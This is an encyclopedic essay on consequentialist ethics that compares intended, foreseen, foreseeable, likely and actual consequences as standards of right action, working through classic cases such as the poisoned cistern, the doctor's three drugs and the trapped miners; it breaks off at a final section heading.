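# Intended and actual consequences in consequentialist ethics

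## What consequentialism judges, and which consequences it can mean

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on consequences. These may be the consequences of the act itself or, in some versions, of something connected with it, such as a rule covering similar acts. The best-known version is utilitarianism, whose classic proponents were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick.

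If consequences determine whether an act is right, it matters whether they are the consequences the agent intended, the ones anybody could have expected, or the ones that came about. These can differ, as in a case Walter Sinnott-Armstrong describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*. Someone gives a friend a set of steak knives to please her. The decorative pattern on the knives reminds her of something horrible her husband did, and in her anger she stabs him to death with one of them. Nobody could have predicted this, but she would not have killed him if the present had been spoons.

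Consequentialism alone does not settle which consequences matter. According to Portmore's *Consequentialism*, its defining feature is that it ranks outcomes and makes the moral status of acts depend on that ranking. Beyond this, he says, consequentialists agree on very little. Even the ranking can be of any sort. Sinnott-Armstrong would count as consequentialist the absurd theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. Classic utilitarianism is much more specific, and Sinnott-Armstrong divides it into eleven claims, most of them logically independent of one another. One is that pleasure is the only good and pain the only bad. Another is that only actual consequences affect whether an act is right, as opposed to foreseen, foreseeable, intended or likely ones. A theorist can reject that claim, keep the other ten and remain a consequentialist.

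### Acts, agents and outcomes

A person who says that something bad happened with the knives may be judging the resulting state of the world, the act of giving the knives, or the giver. The state of the world can be better or worse than it would otherwise have been, and here it is worse because someone died. The act can be right or wrong, and it is permissible if it is not morally wrong. The giver can be a good or bad person, and may or may not deserve blame (be blameworthy). Nobody would blame the giver, but that does not settle whether the act was wrong.

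An act can also be right even when the agent who does it is troubling. In *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, Thornley adapts a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Sarah, a doctor, kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. She knows that no one will find out, the victim has no family or friends, and so on. Act consequentialists, who apply the test of consequences directly to acts, will say that Sarah acts rightly. But even someone who agrees will hesitate to approve of her without reservation.

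One explanation of the hesitation is that we can morally assess things other than acts. In *Global consequentialism*, Greaves (2020) lists decision procedures, character traits, motives and public moral codes. Global consequentialists judge each of these by its own consequences. Ruthless motives do more harm than compassionate ones in most situations, so Sarah can have the wrong motives while doing the right act. Thornley thinks that act consequentialists can explain the hesitation without this extension. On his account, Sarah's killing is evidence that she is ruthless, and so that she has acted wrongly on ordinary days and will do so again. This explanation would fail if Sarah's motives and her ordinary acts had no effect on each other, but he argues that the global consequentialist's explanation would then face a similar problem.

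*The Ambitions of Consequentialism* defends a more modest position, on which consequentialism is only a theory of how people ought to act and the other questions of ethics have non-consequentialist answers. Chappell (2024), in *Consequentialism*, likewise allows that a utilitarian about action may need other resources to explain the rest of moral life. If this is right, a consequentialist can hold that an agent's intentions are important to blame but not to whether the act was right.

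### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

Critics have long complained that nobody could add up all the effects of an act on everyone for all time. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such complaints confuse a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness gives the conditions an act must meet to be right, whether or not the agent can tell that it meets them, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. Sinnott-Armstrong compares the criterion to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball although golfers do not calculate forces before a shot. He also compares it to total return, which is the criterion of a good investment even though the best way to get it may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about returns. Bentham himself did not expect people to work through his calculus of pleasures and pains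 "previously to every moral judgment".

Deliberation has effects of its own, as David Cummiskey points out in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020). A person who is still calculating is not yet doing any good. Railton (1984) gives cases in which thinking about the best result prevents it. A timid employee knows that if he deliberates about whether to ask for a raise, he will lose his nerve. A tightrope walker must not reflect on the value of keeping her concentration. Deliberation can also lead to a regress, since anyone who wants to deliberate for the best length of time must first decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" avoids these problems by being committed to doing what is in fact best, but not to any particular way of finding it out.

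The distinction matters for intentions because aiming at the general good seems to belong to the procedure. Sidgwick wrote that the end that supplies the criterion of rightness need not be the end at which people consciously aim. A father who pulls his daughter out of a river is probably not thinking about overall welfare, but he may still do exactly what a consequentialist criterion requires. Someone who does think about overall welfare may miscalculate and fail to meet that criterion. A further argument is therefore needed to make the agent's aim part of the criterion.

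The term "subjective" can mislead because philosophers use it in different senses. Railton uses "subjective consequentialism" for the view that people should deliberate by trying to identify the best available act. Sinnott-Armstrong uses the same phrase for theories whose criterion rests on intended or foreseen consequences. Cummiskey ties "subjective rightness" to expected consequences. Naming the consequences one has in mind is safer than relying on the term.

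### Intention, motive, desire and foresight

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) retells an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that separates four ideas people tend to blur in ordinary speech. An employer pays a man to pump water into a house's cistern. At some point the man realizes that the water is poisoned, and he keeps pumping.

He intends what he aims at, either as an end or as a means to it. His end is the wage, and his means is to get water into the cistern. His motive is the feeling or desire that leads him to form this intention, such as greed, perhaps, or worry about the rent. He foresees, or predicts, that the people in the house will drink poison, though he may sincerely wish that they would not. The poisoning is a side effect, a consequence that he foresees but aims at neither as an end nor as a means. A rough test is whether his plan would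 have worked just as well if the poison had turned out to be harmless, and it would have.

Now suppose an heir to the house is paying him for the deaths. The poisoning is now his means of earning the wage, so he intends it, however much he regrets it. His motive and every movement of his arms may be the same in both versions. The doctrine of double effect depends on this difference in intention. It holds that a harm may sometimes be permissible as a side effect when it would be wrong as a means to the same good.

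The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intention also differs from desire because it involves commitment, so even a person's strongest desire is not yet an intention. An intention controls what the person does, they tend not to reconsider it, and they base further plans on it. The man at the pump may spend all afternoon wanting to go home, but he intends to go home at six only once he has decided to and begun to plan other things around it.

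The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the man in the original case as poisoning the household *intentionally*, although he does not *intend* to poison anyone, because he knowingly causes the poisoning by doing something else that he does intend. Asking whether he did it intentionally is therefore an unreliable way to find out what he was aiming at.

Utilitarians drew some of these distinctions early. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill answers the Rev. J. Llewellyn Davies, who had imagined a tyrant saving his enemy from drowning in order to torture him afterwards, and had objected that the motive makes this rescue wrong. Mill replies that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in more than motive, because his rescue is the first step of a different and far worse act. The morality of an action, Mill writes, "depends entirely upon the intention", meaning what the agent wills to do. The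 motive is the feeling that makes the agent will it. When the motive makes no difference to the act, it makes none to the act's morality, though it greatly affects our estimate of the agent. This passage is surprising if classic utilitarians thought that only actual consequences count. At the least, Mill thought that one must know the intention to know which act is being judged.

### Five readings of "consequences"

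With these terms in hand it is possible to say what each reading of "consequences" includes.

- **Actual consequences** are everything that comes about because the act was done and would not have come about otherwise.
- **Objectively likely consequences** are those that were probable given the facts, whether or not the agent was in a position to know those facts.
- **Foreseeable consequences** are those the agent could reasonably have predicted.
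- **Foreseen consequences** are those the agent in fact predicted.
- **Intended consequences** are those the agent aimed at, as an end or as a means.

The definition of actual consequences is broad enough to include the husband's death, since his wife would not have killed him without the gift of knives. Most people, and the law, would say that her voluntary act, not the gift, caused the death. Sinnott-Armstrong observes that a consequentialist could adopt this narrower notion of cause and ignore whatever follows an intervening choice or coincidence. He knows of nobody who has developed this idea, and it is far from the tradition, which counts everything that results from an act.

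He uses the example of a family with some rotten meat to separate the readings. Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing the rot on it, though he would have noticed if he had been paying attention. His wife Carol notices the rot but serves the meat anyway because she does not want to buy more, and she hopes that nobody will get sick. Their son Don feeds it to his little sister, but he knows too little about food to be able to know that rotten meat is dangerous. In each case a child falls ill. The table also includes the person who gave the knives, on the assumption that everyone had a harmless alternative.

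| Who acts | Actual | Objectively likely | Foreseeable | Foreseen | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giver of the knives | wrong | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Don | wrong | wrong | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Bob | wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Carol | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong |

Sinnott-Armstrong states most of the verdicts on the family himself, and the others follow from his descriptions. From left to right in the table, each reading judges one fewer person's act wrong than the reading before it. The verdict on Carol is awkward. She knows that the meat is rotten and accepts the danger to her children to save the cost of another meal, yet her act is not wrong under a theory that counts only intended consequences. That theory would condemn a cook who served the meat in order to make the children ill, but no one in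 the table does that.

Carol's case also depends on how much certainty foresight requires. She hopes the children will be fine, so she cannot be sure they will fall ill, but Sinnott-Armstrong still treats the illness as something she foresees. That seems right, since otherwise anyone could escape the charge by being a little optimistic. Foreseeing a harm must then include foreseeing a serious risk of it.

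The intended reading is sometimes stricter than the others. A cook might serve sound meat in the false belief that it is rotten, hoping to make a rival ill. If the rival enjoys the meal and comes to no harm, and no harm was likely, the cook did nothing wrong on the actual and objectively likely readings, but he acted wrongly on the intended reading.

### How intended value departs from expected value

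People who give up actual consequences as the standard usually turn to expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Judging an act by its expected value differs in two respects from judging it by what the agent intended, and either difference can be large. The two standards are easy to confuse because both look at the act as it stood before its outcome was known.

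Intended value leaves out side effects. Suppose the man at the pump is certain to earn a wage worth 10 units of value, and there is a 0.9 probability that the household suffers a loss worth 1,000. The value of what he intends is 10, but the expected value of his pumping is 10 − (0.9 × 1,000), or −890. More information would not close this gap, because he already knows the risk. The poisoning is missing from his intended value only because he is not aiming at it. Good side effects are left out too. If a farmer plants a hedge to keep sheep in, knowing that it will also shelter his neighbor's crops from the wind, the shelter adds nothing to the intended value of planting it.

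Intended value also doesn't depend on how likely success is. Suppose a rescue team can try only one of two plans. The ambitious plan is meant to save 100 people and has a 5 percent chance of working. The cautious plan is meant to save 20 and has a 90 percent chance. If a plan fails, it saves no one, and neither plan has side effects. The ambitious plan has the higher intended value (100 lives against 20), but the cautious plan has the higher expected value (18 lives against 5).

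Philosophers disagree about whether a team can intend to save 100 people at such low odds. Some, among them Gilbert Harman and David Velleman, hold that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it, so a team without that belief intends only to *try*. Donald Davidson's example of the carbon copier suggests otherwise. A man who is trying to make ten carbon copies at once as he writes may be making them intentionally, even though he doesn't know whether he is succeeding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as unsettled. On either view, there can still be a gap between what a team intends and what is likely, because a belief in success can be badly mistaken. A team that wrongly believed its ambitious plan would work would intend to save 100 people, and its chance of doing so would still be 5 percent.

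Both omissions show up in a simple formula. Let *V* be the value of what the agent aims at, *p* the probability that it comes about, and *S* the expected value of everything else that the act may bring, good or bad. Then

expected value = *pV* + *S*

while the intended value is simply *V*. Intended value therefore exceeds expected value by (1 − *p*)*V* − *S*. For the man at the pump *p* is 1 and the whole difference of 900 comes from *S*. For the ambitious rescue *S* is 0 and the whole difference of 95 comes from the small chance of success. The two figures agree when success is certain and the other effects come to nothing on balance; otherwise they agree only if the two omissions happen to cancel out.

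## Actual or expected results as the standard of right action

Consequentialists have argued more about whether an act's actual consequences or its expected value makes it right than about intended value. G. E. Moore gave the best-known defense of the actual-consequences standard in his *Ethics* (1912). On his view, an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have had better total consequences, and wrong otherwise. Broad (1914) compared this with Bertrand Russell's theory, which appealed to probable consequences. He found Moore's theory simpler but "at first sight, much more paradoxical".

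Objectivism is the view that what people ought to do does not depend on their beliefs or their evidence. Subjectivists hold that beliefs or evidence do matter. Moore's theory is objectivist, and Spelman notes in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* that philosophers have traditionally given Kantianism and virtue ethics an objectivist form as well. W. D. Ross changed sides. According to Zimmerman's *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, he proposed an objective view of obligation in *The Right and the Good* and repudiated it in *Foundations of Ethics*.

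### Wrong but not to blame

Moore knew that bad luck was the most serious difficulty for his view. Suppose a man takes every possible care to find out which course is best and chooses it for that reason, but an accident he could not have foreseen makes it turn out worse than another would have. Moore accepts that the man acted wrongly. He thinks we naturally want to say that the man is not to blame, which is different from saying that he acted rightly. The man may even deserve praise despite having acted wrongly.

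In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sinnott-Armstrong gives the example of Alice, who finds a runaway teenager asking for money to get home. She reasonably believes that a bus ticket will help, so she buys one and puts the runaway on the bus. The bus has a freak accident and the runaway dies. If actual consequences are the standard, Alice acted wrongly, and some critics find this absurd enough to refute classic utilitarianism. Some utilitarians reply, as Moore did, that this is blameless wrongdoing, because Alice had good motives and could not have foreseen the harm. Her inability to foresee the harm seems to excuse her more than her motives do. If she had bought the ticket only because the teenager was annoying her, we would think less of her, but we still would not blame her for the crash.

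The expected-value standard avoids the problem. Suppose that a safe journey home is worth 100, a fatal crash is worth −100,000, and the chance of a crash is one in ten million. Buying the ticket then has an expected value of about 99.99. That figure depends on the probabilities at the time Alice bought the ticket, so the crash does not change it. If nothing else she could have done had a higher expected value, she acted rightly even though the crash occurred.

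Objectivists reply that wrongdoing without blame is more familiar than the critics suppose. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, describes someone who leaves a cloakroom with another person's jacket, which is identical to his own. He has violated the owner's right to the jacket, but if he had no way of knowing, nobody should be indignant with him. Graham treats a far worse accident the same way. Chen flips a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. All Chen's evidence indicates that this will only turn on the light, but somebody has wired the switch to a bomb, and twenty people die. According to the objectivist, Chen acted wrongly but is blameless. She would even have been blameworthy for not flipping the switch, since as far as she could tell, she could help without any sacrifice.

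Whether this is convincing depends on how closely wrongness and blame are connected. Cummiskey, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, imagines someone who rescues an infant from a pond, not knowing that the child will grow up to be the next Hitler. He says that calling an act wrong implies that it is blameworthy, so it is counterintuitive to call this rescue wrong. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, considers the similar claim that Hitler's parents acted wrongly in having a child. He thinks it sounds absurd only because we hear blame in it, when all it means is that the act would have been wrong if they had known what would follow. This reading makes the claim easier to accept but less distinctive, because someone who judges acts by their expected value can also agree with it. If the parents had known, the expected value of having the child would have been terrible too.

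Moore's reply also applies to the reverse case, in which a person chooses what looks like the worse course but an accident makes it the best. Moore says that this person acted rightly but may still deserve the strongest condemnation. He calls this a paradox and sees no reason not to accept it.

### The doctor and the miners

Moore's reply is harder to apply to someone who is still deciding what to do. If the evidence strongly favors one course, surely the person ought to take it, whatever happens later. Moore answers that we are justified in *saying* that the person ought to take it, even if this turns out to be false, because we are justified in saying many things that are only very probable. This answer assumes that the sensible choice is the one that will probably have the best results.

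In a case that others have adapted from Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991), a doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the condition but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which. Suppose that relief is worth 80, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000, and that on her evidence B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

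| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

The expected value of B is (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −1,000), or −450, and C has the same expected value. The doctor knows that A is not the best drug, because one of the other two is the cure and would be worth 20 more. Yet A seems to be the right drug to prescribe, and gambling on B or C would be reckless.

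Moore's answer does not help here, since there is no chance that A is the best drug. His answer is also doubtful where one option probably *is* best. Suppose a test makes it 95 percent likely that B is the cure. B will then almost certainly have the best results, but its expected value is only 95 − 50, or 45, still well below A's. The doctor would have to be more than 98 percent sure before B came out ahead. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, make the same point with a driver at a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably the best thing to do, but nobody would be justified in saying that the driver ought to do it. If the danger were a mud puddle instead of a collision, the answer might be different, even with the same probabilities and ranking of outcomes, because it also matters how much better or worse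 the outcomes are.

Parfit's example has the same structure, and he credits it to Donald Regan. In Kolodny and MacFarlane's telling, floodwater is rising and ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers do not know which, and they have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the shaft the miners are in, all ten live, but if they block the other one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water spreads between the shafts and only the lowest miner drowns. When the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five people on average and blocking neither saves nine. Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither, and they think most reasonable non-consequentialist theories agree.

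Against the actual-consequences standard, the argument runs as follows.

1. The rescuers ought to block neither shaft.
2. Blocking neither shaft will not have the best actual consequences, and the rescuers know this, because blocking the right one would save a tenth miner.
3. If the actual-consequences standard is correct, the rescuers ought to do only what will have the best actual consequences.
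4. So the actual-consequences standard is not correct.

The same argument works for the doctor, with drug A in place of blocking neither shaft. The second premise follows from the description of the case, and the third from the definition of the standard. Anyone who wants to keep the standard must therefore either deny that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft or claim that "ought" has different meanings in the first and third premises.

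### Can a conscientious person knowingly do wrong?

Graham argues, against the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, that an objectivist can explain why a good doctor prescribes A without saying that it is the right act. A conscientious person cares about avoiding the worst wrongs as well as fulfilling obligations. Suppose we measure how wrong an act is by how far it falls short of the best one available. Prescribing A is certain to be wrong by 20. Prescribing B is as likely to be right as to be wrong by 1,100, so its expected wrongness is 550. A doctor who wants to keep expected wrongness low will prescribe A, knowing that it is wrong.

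On this measure, though, the objectivist always gives the same advice as the expected-value theorist. An act's expected wrongness is the expected value of the best available result minus the expected value of the act. The best available result is the same whichever act the agent picks, so the act with the lowest expected wrongness is the one with the highest expected value. Zimmerman charges that Graham's objectivism differs from his own view only in terminology. If he is right, the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the doctor's sensible choice "wrong". An objectivist could reject this measure of wrongness, but would then need another that still favors drug A.

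Graham uses the same tools to answer the common complaint that objectivism is useless to people who lack the facts. In his example, Lopez knows that pressing a button has a 50 percent chance of doing more good than not pressing it and a 50 percent chance of doing nothing. She needs only an objective form of utilitarianism to conclude that she should press it. In harder cases, she can combine the theory's verdicts about each possible outcome with a reasonable decision theory, a set of rules for choosing under uncertainty. A critic may object that she is then no longer using the moral theory alone. Graham replies that nobody uses a subjective theory alone either, because applying it takes deductive reasoning. This is a good answer to the charge of uselessness, but it does not by itself explain why a person devoted to avoiding wrongdoing should settle for an act she knows to be wrong.

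Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, defends the claim that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft by arguing that learning all the facts afterwards would not change how they judge their action. Suppose they block shaft A on a guess and then learn that the miners were there. We should be glad that ten people are alive, but Andrić thinks it is still natural to say that the rescuers took an irresponsible risk and should not have done it. If they had blocked neither shaft and one miner had died, they would still think they had acted rightly.

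Andrić contrasts this with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while trying, on the best evidence he had, to avoid doing either. When Oedipus learns the truth, he judges that his acts had only seemed right. Andrić admits that this case appears to count against subjectivism and leaves the tension unresolved. The cases may seem to conflict because the rescuers know that their guess could kill ten people, whereas Oedipus does not know that he is running a risk at all. Objectivism is most plausible when the agent is unaware of the danger, as Chen also is, and least plausible when the agent knows about the danger and can guard against it.

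Andrić also argues from blame. The rescuers would deserve blame for saving all ten by luck, and agents deserve blame only for what they ought not to have done, so the rescuers ought not to have done it. Moore would reject the second premise, since he accepts that people can deserve condemnation for right acts. Andrić concedes that this premise is controversial but thinks it is plausible enough that those who reject it owe us a reason.

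### One "ought" or two

The two views could be reconciled by distinguishing two senses of "right". Parfit calls an act objectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given what they have reason to believe. For an act consequentialist, the objectively right act has the best actual outcome, and the subjectively right act has the greatest expected goodness. Drug A is then subjectively right and objectively wrong, without contradiction. Parfit thinks that objective rightness is a moral theory's ideal but has little practical importance, because we should aim at subjective rightness when deciding what to do.

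Graham denies that this dissolves the dispute. A conscientious person who asks what it would be wrong to do is asking a single question, and the two sides disagree about which facts determine the answer. Parfit would presumably reply that subjective rightness determines the answer for someone deciding what to do, but he would then be taking a side in the dispute.

Kolodny and MacFarlane object that distinguishing two senses of "ought" cannot explain advice. Suppose the rescuers conclude that they ought to block neither shaft, and an adviser who knows where the miners are says, "No, you ought to block shaft A." She seems to be contradicting them. But if they mean the subjective "ought" and she means the objective one, their claims are compatible, so they do not disagree. Pure subjectivism also has trouble explaining her advice. If "ought" always depends on the rescuers' own evidence, she would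 be giving an opinion about what that evidence supports, which is not what she is doing. A subjectivist may answer that her words give the rescuers new evidence and so make her advice true. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this fails if the rescuers distrust her, since they then learn nothing from what she says.

They also argue that two senses are not enough. Suppose the adviser does not know where the miners are but knows more than the rescuers about how water moves. She can see that leaving both shafts open will save all ten miners if they are in A and drown them all if they are in B, that blocking B will do the reverse, and that blocking A is certain to save nine. She will tell the rescuers to block A. That is not the best choice given all the facts, because one of the other two plans would save all ten. It is also not the best choice on the rescuers' evidence, which still favors blocking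 neither shaft. Her "ought" must therefore depend on a third body of information, and further examples would require more, leading to what Jackson calls an "annoying profusion of 'oughts'".

Kolodny and MacFarlane's own solution starts from two natural thoughts about the mine, that if the miners are in shaft A we ought to block A, and that if they are in B we ought to block B. Since the miners must be in one or the other, it seems to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts, which contradicts the conclusion that we ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane keep all of the starting claims and reject the inference. They argue that modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", is not valid for every ordinary "if" sentence, though they say most everyday reasoning that uses it still works. Andrić thinks this drastic step is unnecessary. He reads "we ought to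 block A if they are there" as a remark about what would be the best thing to happen, as when someone says an earthquake ought not to have happened, and it does not follow from such a remark that anyone ought to try to block A.

A later puzzle challenges even the objective "ought". If the rescuers objectively ought to block A or objectively ought to block B, then either way the act they ought to do involves blocking a shaft. So it seems they can know that they objectively ought to block a shaft, although acting on this knowledge would be foolish. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) rejects the inference from "they ought to block A" to "they ought to block a shaft". Someone who sets out to block a shaft might block the wrong one and kill everybody, and it is not true that they objectively ought to do that. On this view, only the specific "ought" holds, either for A or for B, and the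 rescuers cannot know which.

### Whose probabilities count

The doctor has assumed that B and C are equally likely to cure the patient. It matters whether these probabilities reflect her own opinion, her evidence, or an objective feature of the world.

If rightness depends on the probabilities the doctor herself assigns, carelessness can make a reckless act right. Suppose she becomes 99 percent sure, for no good reason, that B is the cure. The expected value of B is then 99 − 10, or 89, and she ought to prescribe it. Parfit avoids this result by making subjective rightness depend on what agents ought to believe, because he holds that unreasonable beliefs cannot justify acts. Graham lists Jackson among those who make wrongness depend partly on the agent's beliefs about nonmoral matters. Even on that view, the agent's beliefs determine only the probabilities of the outcomes and not their value,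 so a doctor who thinks that death is good for her patients does not make it right to prescribe a fatal drug.

Those who prefer evidence must say which evidence counts. The doctor may not have read the label on the bottle, or she may be able to run a test. The expected-value standard can treat the test as one more option. If the test would identify the cure for certain, testing first is worth 100 minus any value lost by testing, so it beats giving A at once whenever that loss is less than 20. The unread label is harder to deal with. It raises the same difficulty as the rot that Bob failed to notice, because if the doctor's evidence does not include the label, the standard excuses her for not reading it.

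Zimmerman (2006) defends maximizing expected value against two rivals, maximizing actual value and doing what one *perceives* as maximizing actual value. The second rival cannot recommend drug A, because the doctor does not perceive A as the best drug. Zimmerman grants that his own view may not be very helpful to people who do not know what they ought to do. A doctor who is unsure what her evidence supports will be unsure which drug has the greatest expected value.

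Objective chances do not depend on what anybody knows. If expected value is calculated from them, Alice did nothing wrong as long as the crash was still physically unlikely when she bought the ticket. But this calculation may not justify the doctor's caution, because chemistry already determines which drug is the cure. The objective chance that B will cure the patient may therefore be 1 or 0, in which case expected value gives the same answer as actual consequences. The calculation does not justify the rescuers' caution either, because the miners are already in one shaft or the other. Caution is sensible in these two cases because the agents are ignorant, so anyone who uses the cases to defend expected value needs probabilities that reflect that ignorance.

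Objective chances might still be needed for another reason. Moore's standard requires comparing what happened with what *would* have happened if the agent had acted differently, and there may not always be a fact about the latter, such as which bus the runaway would have taken if Alice had given the runaway money instead. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that the foundations of objective consequentialism are highly dubious, quite apart from our ignorance of distant effects. The possible rescues he considers include defining consequences by objective probabilities and defining them by subjective or evidential ones. If actual consequences cannot be compared without probabilities, Moore's theory is less simple than Broad thought.

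### Where the agent's aim drops out

None of these probabilities measures what the agent is trying to do. The subjectivism in the dispute about drugs and miners concerns the agent's information, and Graham explicitly sets the agent's motivation aside. Even the version based on the doctor's own beliefs counts only how likely she thinks each result is, not which result she aims at.

Suppose two doctors each prescribe drug B. One hopes for a complete cure and is willing to gamble for it, while the other wants the patient dead. They have the same evidence, both think the drug is equally likely to cure or kill, and neither will do anything further whatever happens. Each prescription has an expected value of −450, so by the expected-value standard both doctors act wrongly and, judging by the figures alone, equally so. If B turns out to be the cure, then by Moore's standard both acted rightly, even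 though one intended to kill the patient.

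## Where consequentialist theories make room for intentions

A theory that counts intentions can distinguish between the two doctors who prescribe drug B. The simplest such theory holds that an act is right if its intended consequences are good. Under this theory, the doctor who wants a cure acts rightly despite risking the patient's life, and the doctor who wants the patient dead acts wrongly even if the drug cures the patient.

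The main argument for this intended-consequences standard is that people control what they aim at, but what happens also depends on other people and on luck. It seems unfair to let luck decide whether someone acted rightly. Rosebury (2021), in *Informed Altruism and Utilitarianism*, adds that mature adults can normally know at the time whether they are acting rightly. If actual consequences were the standard, they would have to wait for an indefinite series of later events to find out. In his view, if an attempted murder accidentally saves the intended victim's life, the victim is lucky, but the act is no more right.

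This argument is weaker than it seems, because people control more than their aims. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik describes a woman who gives her sick rabbit far too many pills without reading the dosage label, and the rabbit gets worse. Her aim was to cure it, so she acted rightly by the intended-consequences standard. But reading the label was as much under her control as her aim was. If she had read it and tripled the dose anyway, hoping for a faster cure and knowing that the rabbit might die, she would still have acted rightly by that standard, because it ignores both the risk and the small chance of success.

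Rosebury has a second condition that deals with such cases. Under his theory, Informed Altruism, an act is right or commendable if and only if the agent intends to benefit others or prevent harm to them, and has informed the decision as well as one can reasonably expect in the circumstances. What one can reasonably expect depends on the agent's abilities, the complexity of the decision and the stakes. Neville Chamberlain acted rightly in signing the Munich agreement with Hitler if he met both conditions. Churchill also acted rightly in campaigning against Chamberlain's policy if he met them too.

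The rabbit's owner fails the second condition, and presumably so does the doctor who gambles on drug B. Rosebury also applies it to the harder case of a young man who has heard nothing but Nazi propaganda and kills people because he sincerely believes that this will save lives. Unless the young man is incapable of moral decisions, Rosebury says, he has failed to give enough weight to obvious facts. In all these cases the agent has a good aim, but Rosebury condemns the act because of what the agent knew or should have known about its likely results. This is much closer to a standard of foreseeable consequences than the simple theory was.

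Rosebury presents his theory as a rival to consequentialism, but he thinks a utilitarian who judges acts by their foreseeable consequences is already close to his view. He argues that, on a consequentialist theory, consequences that have not occurred and may never occur cannot make an act right. He concludes that such a utilitarian is really weighing the agent's more or less well-informed hopes. The two doctors are a counterexample, since the expected-value standard gives them the same score despite their opposite hopes.

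### What Bentham and Sidgwick meant by "intention"

The classical utilitarians wrote a good deal about intention but used the word broadly. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham (1789) calls a consequence directly intentional when the prospect of producing it helped cause the person to act. He calls it obliquely intentional when the person thought it likely but the prospect played no part in the decision. He illustrates this by imagining several versions of what Sir Walter Tyrrel was thinking when he shot and killed King William II of England while they were hunting.

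| What Tyrrel was thinking | Bentham's term for the king's death | What kind of consequence it is |
|---|---|---|
| He did not think of killing the king, or saw no danger of it | unintentional | neither intended nor foreseen |
| He aimed at a stag but saw that he was as likely to kill the king | obliquely intentional | side effect |
| He wanted to rob the king's body | directly intentional, as a means | intended as a means |
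| He hated the king and wanted him dead | directly intentional, as an end | intended as an end |

In the second version, Tyrrel does not want to kill the king, and his plan would succeed just as well if the king were unharmed. Bentham still counts the death as intentional.

Bentham also calls an intention good if the consequences would have been beneficial had they turned out as the agent thought likely. Suppose a man prosecutes an enemy out of malice, wrongly believing him to be guilty. The motive is bad, and so are the consequences, because an innocent person suffers the shame and anxiety of a prosecution. But Bentham calls the intention good, because punishing a real criminal would have protected the public. The prosecutor was presumably aiming at his enemy's suffering, so Bentham must be judging the intention by the results the prosecutor expected rather than by his aim.

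In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick proposes that "intention" should include all the consequences of an act that the agent foresees as certain or probable. He argues that people cannot escape responsibility for a harm they foresaw by pleading that they did not desire it, because they chose it along with the act's other consequences. By this definition, the man who pumps poisoned water into the cistern intends to poison the household, although he only wants his wage. Sidgwick's own example is a man who commits perjury to save a parent's life, and he says that the man's motive is good but his intention is wrong.

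An intended-consequences standard that uses this definition is equivalent to a foreseen-consequences standard. If it also weights each consequence by the probability the agent assigns to it, it becomes an expected-value standard. It then counts both side effects and the chance of failure, but it can no longer draw the distinction between means and side effects that the doctrine of double effect depends on.

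Widening the definition does not help with the rabbit's owner in the original case, or with Bob and his rotten hamburger, because neither of them foresaw any harm. Bentham calls an act heedless if a person of ordinary prudence and benevolence would probably have paid enough attention to prevent the harm, and he calls an act based on a false belief rash if such a person would have checked the belief and found the mistake. He can therefore say that the owner had a good intention but was heedless. The test for heedlessness, like Rosebury's second condition, depends on what she could have found out.

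Bentham and Sidgwick both distinguish motives from intentions. *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives* gives the example of two police informers. Jane tells the police where a fugitive is hiding because she wants revenge, while Anita tells them out of public spirit. Someone who thinks that Jane acts wrongly and Anita rightly probably believes that a motive can make an act right or wrong. Consequentialists from Bentham to Moore were skeptical of that view.

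Sidgwick's reason for skepticism is again about control. He returns to the malicious prosecutor and supposes that prosecuting is clearly the man's duty and that nobody else could do it as well as he could. He says it would be absurd to tell the man to leave his duty undone because he cannot get rid of his malice. The man can and should resist the temptation to insult his enemy or take an unfair advantage, but those would be separate acts. Sidgwick is not aware of any power to act from only one of two motives when both prompt exactly the same act. If he is right, the argument from control supports judging acts by intentions but not by motives.

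### Mill's two rescuers

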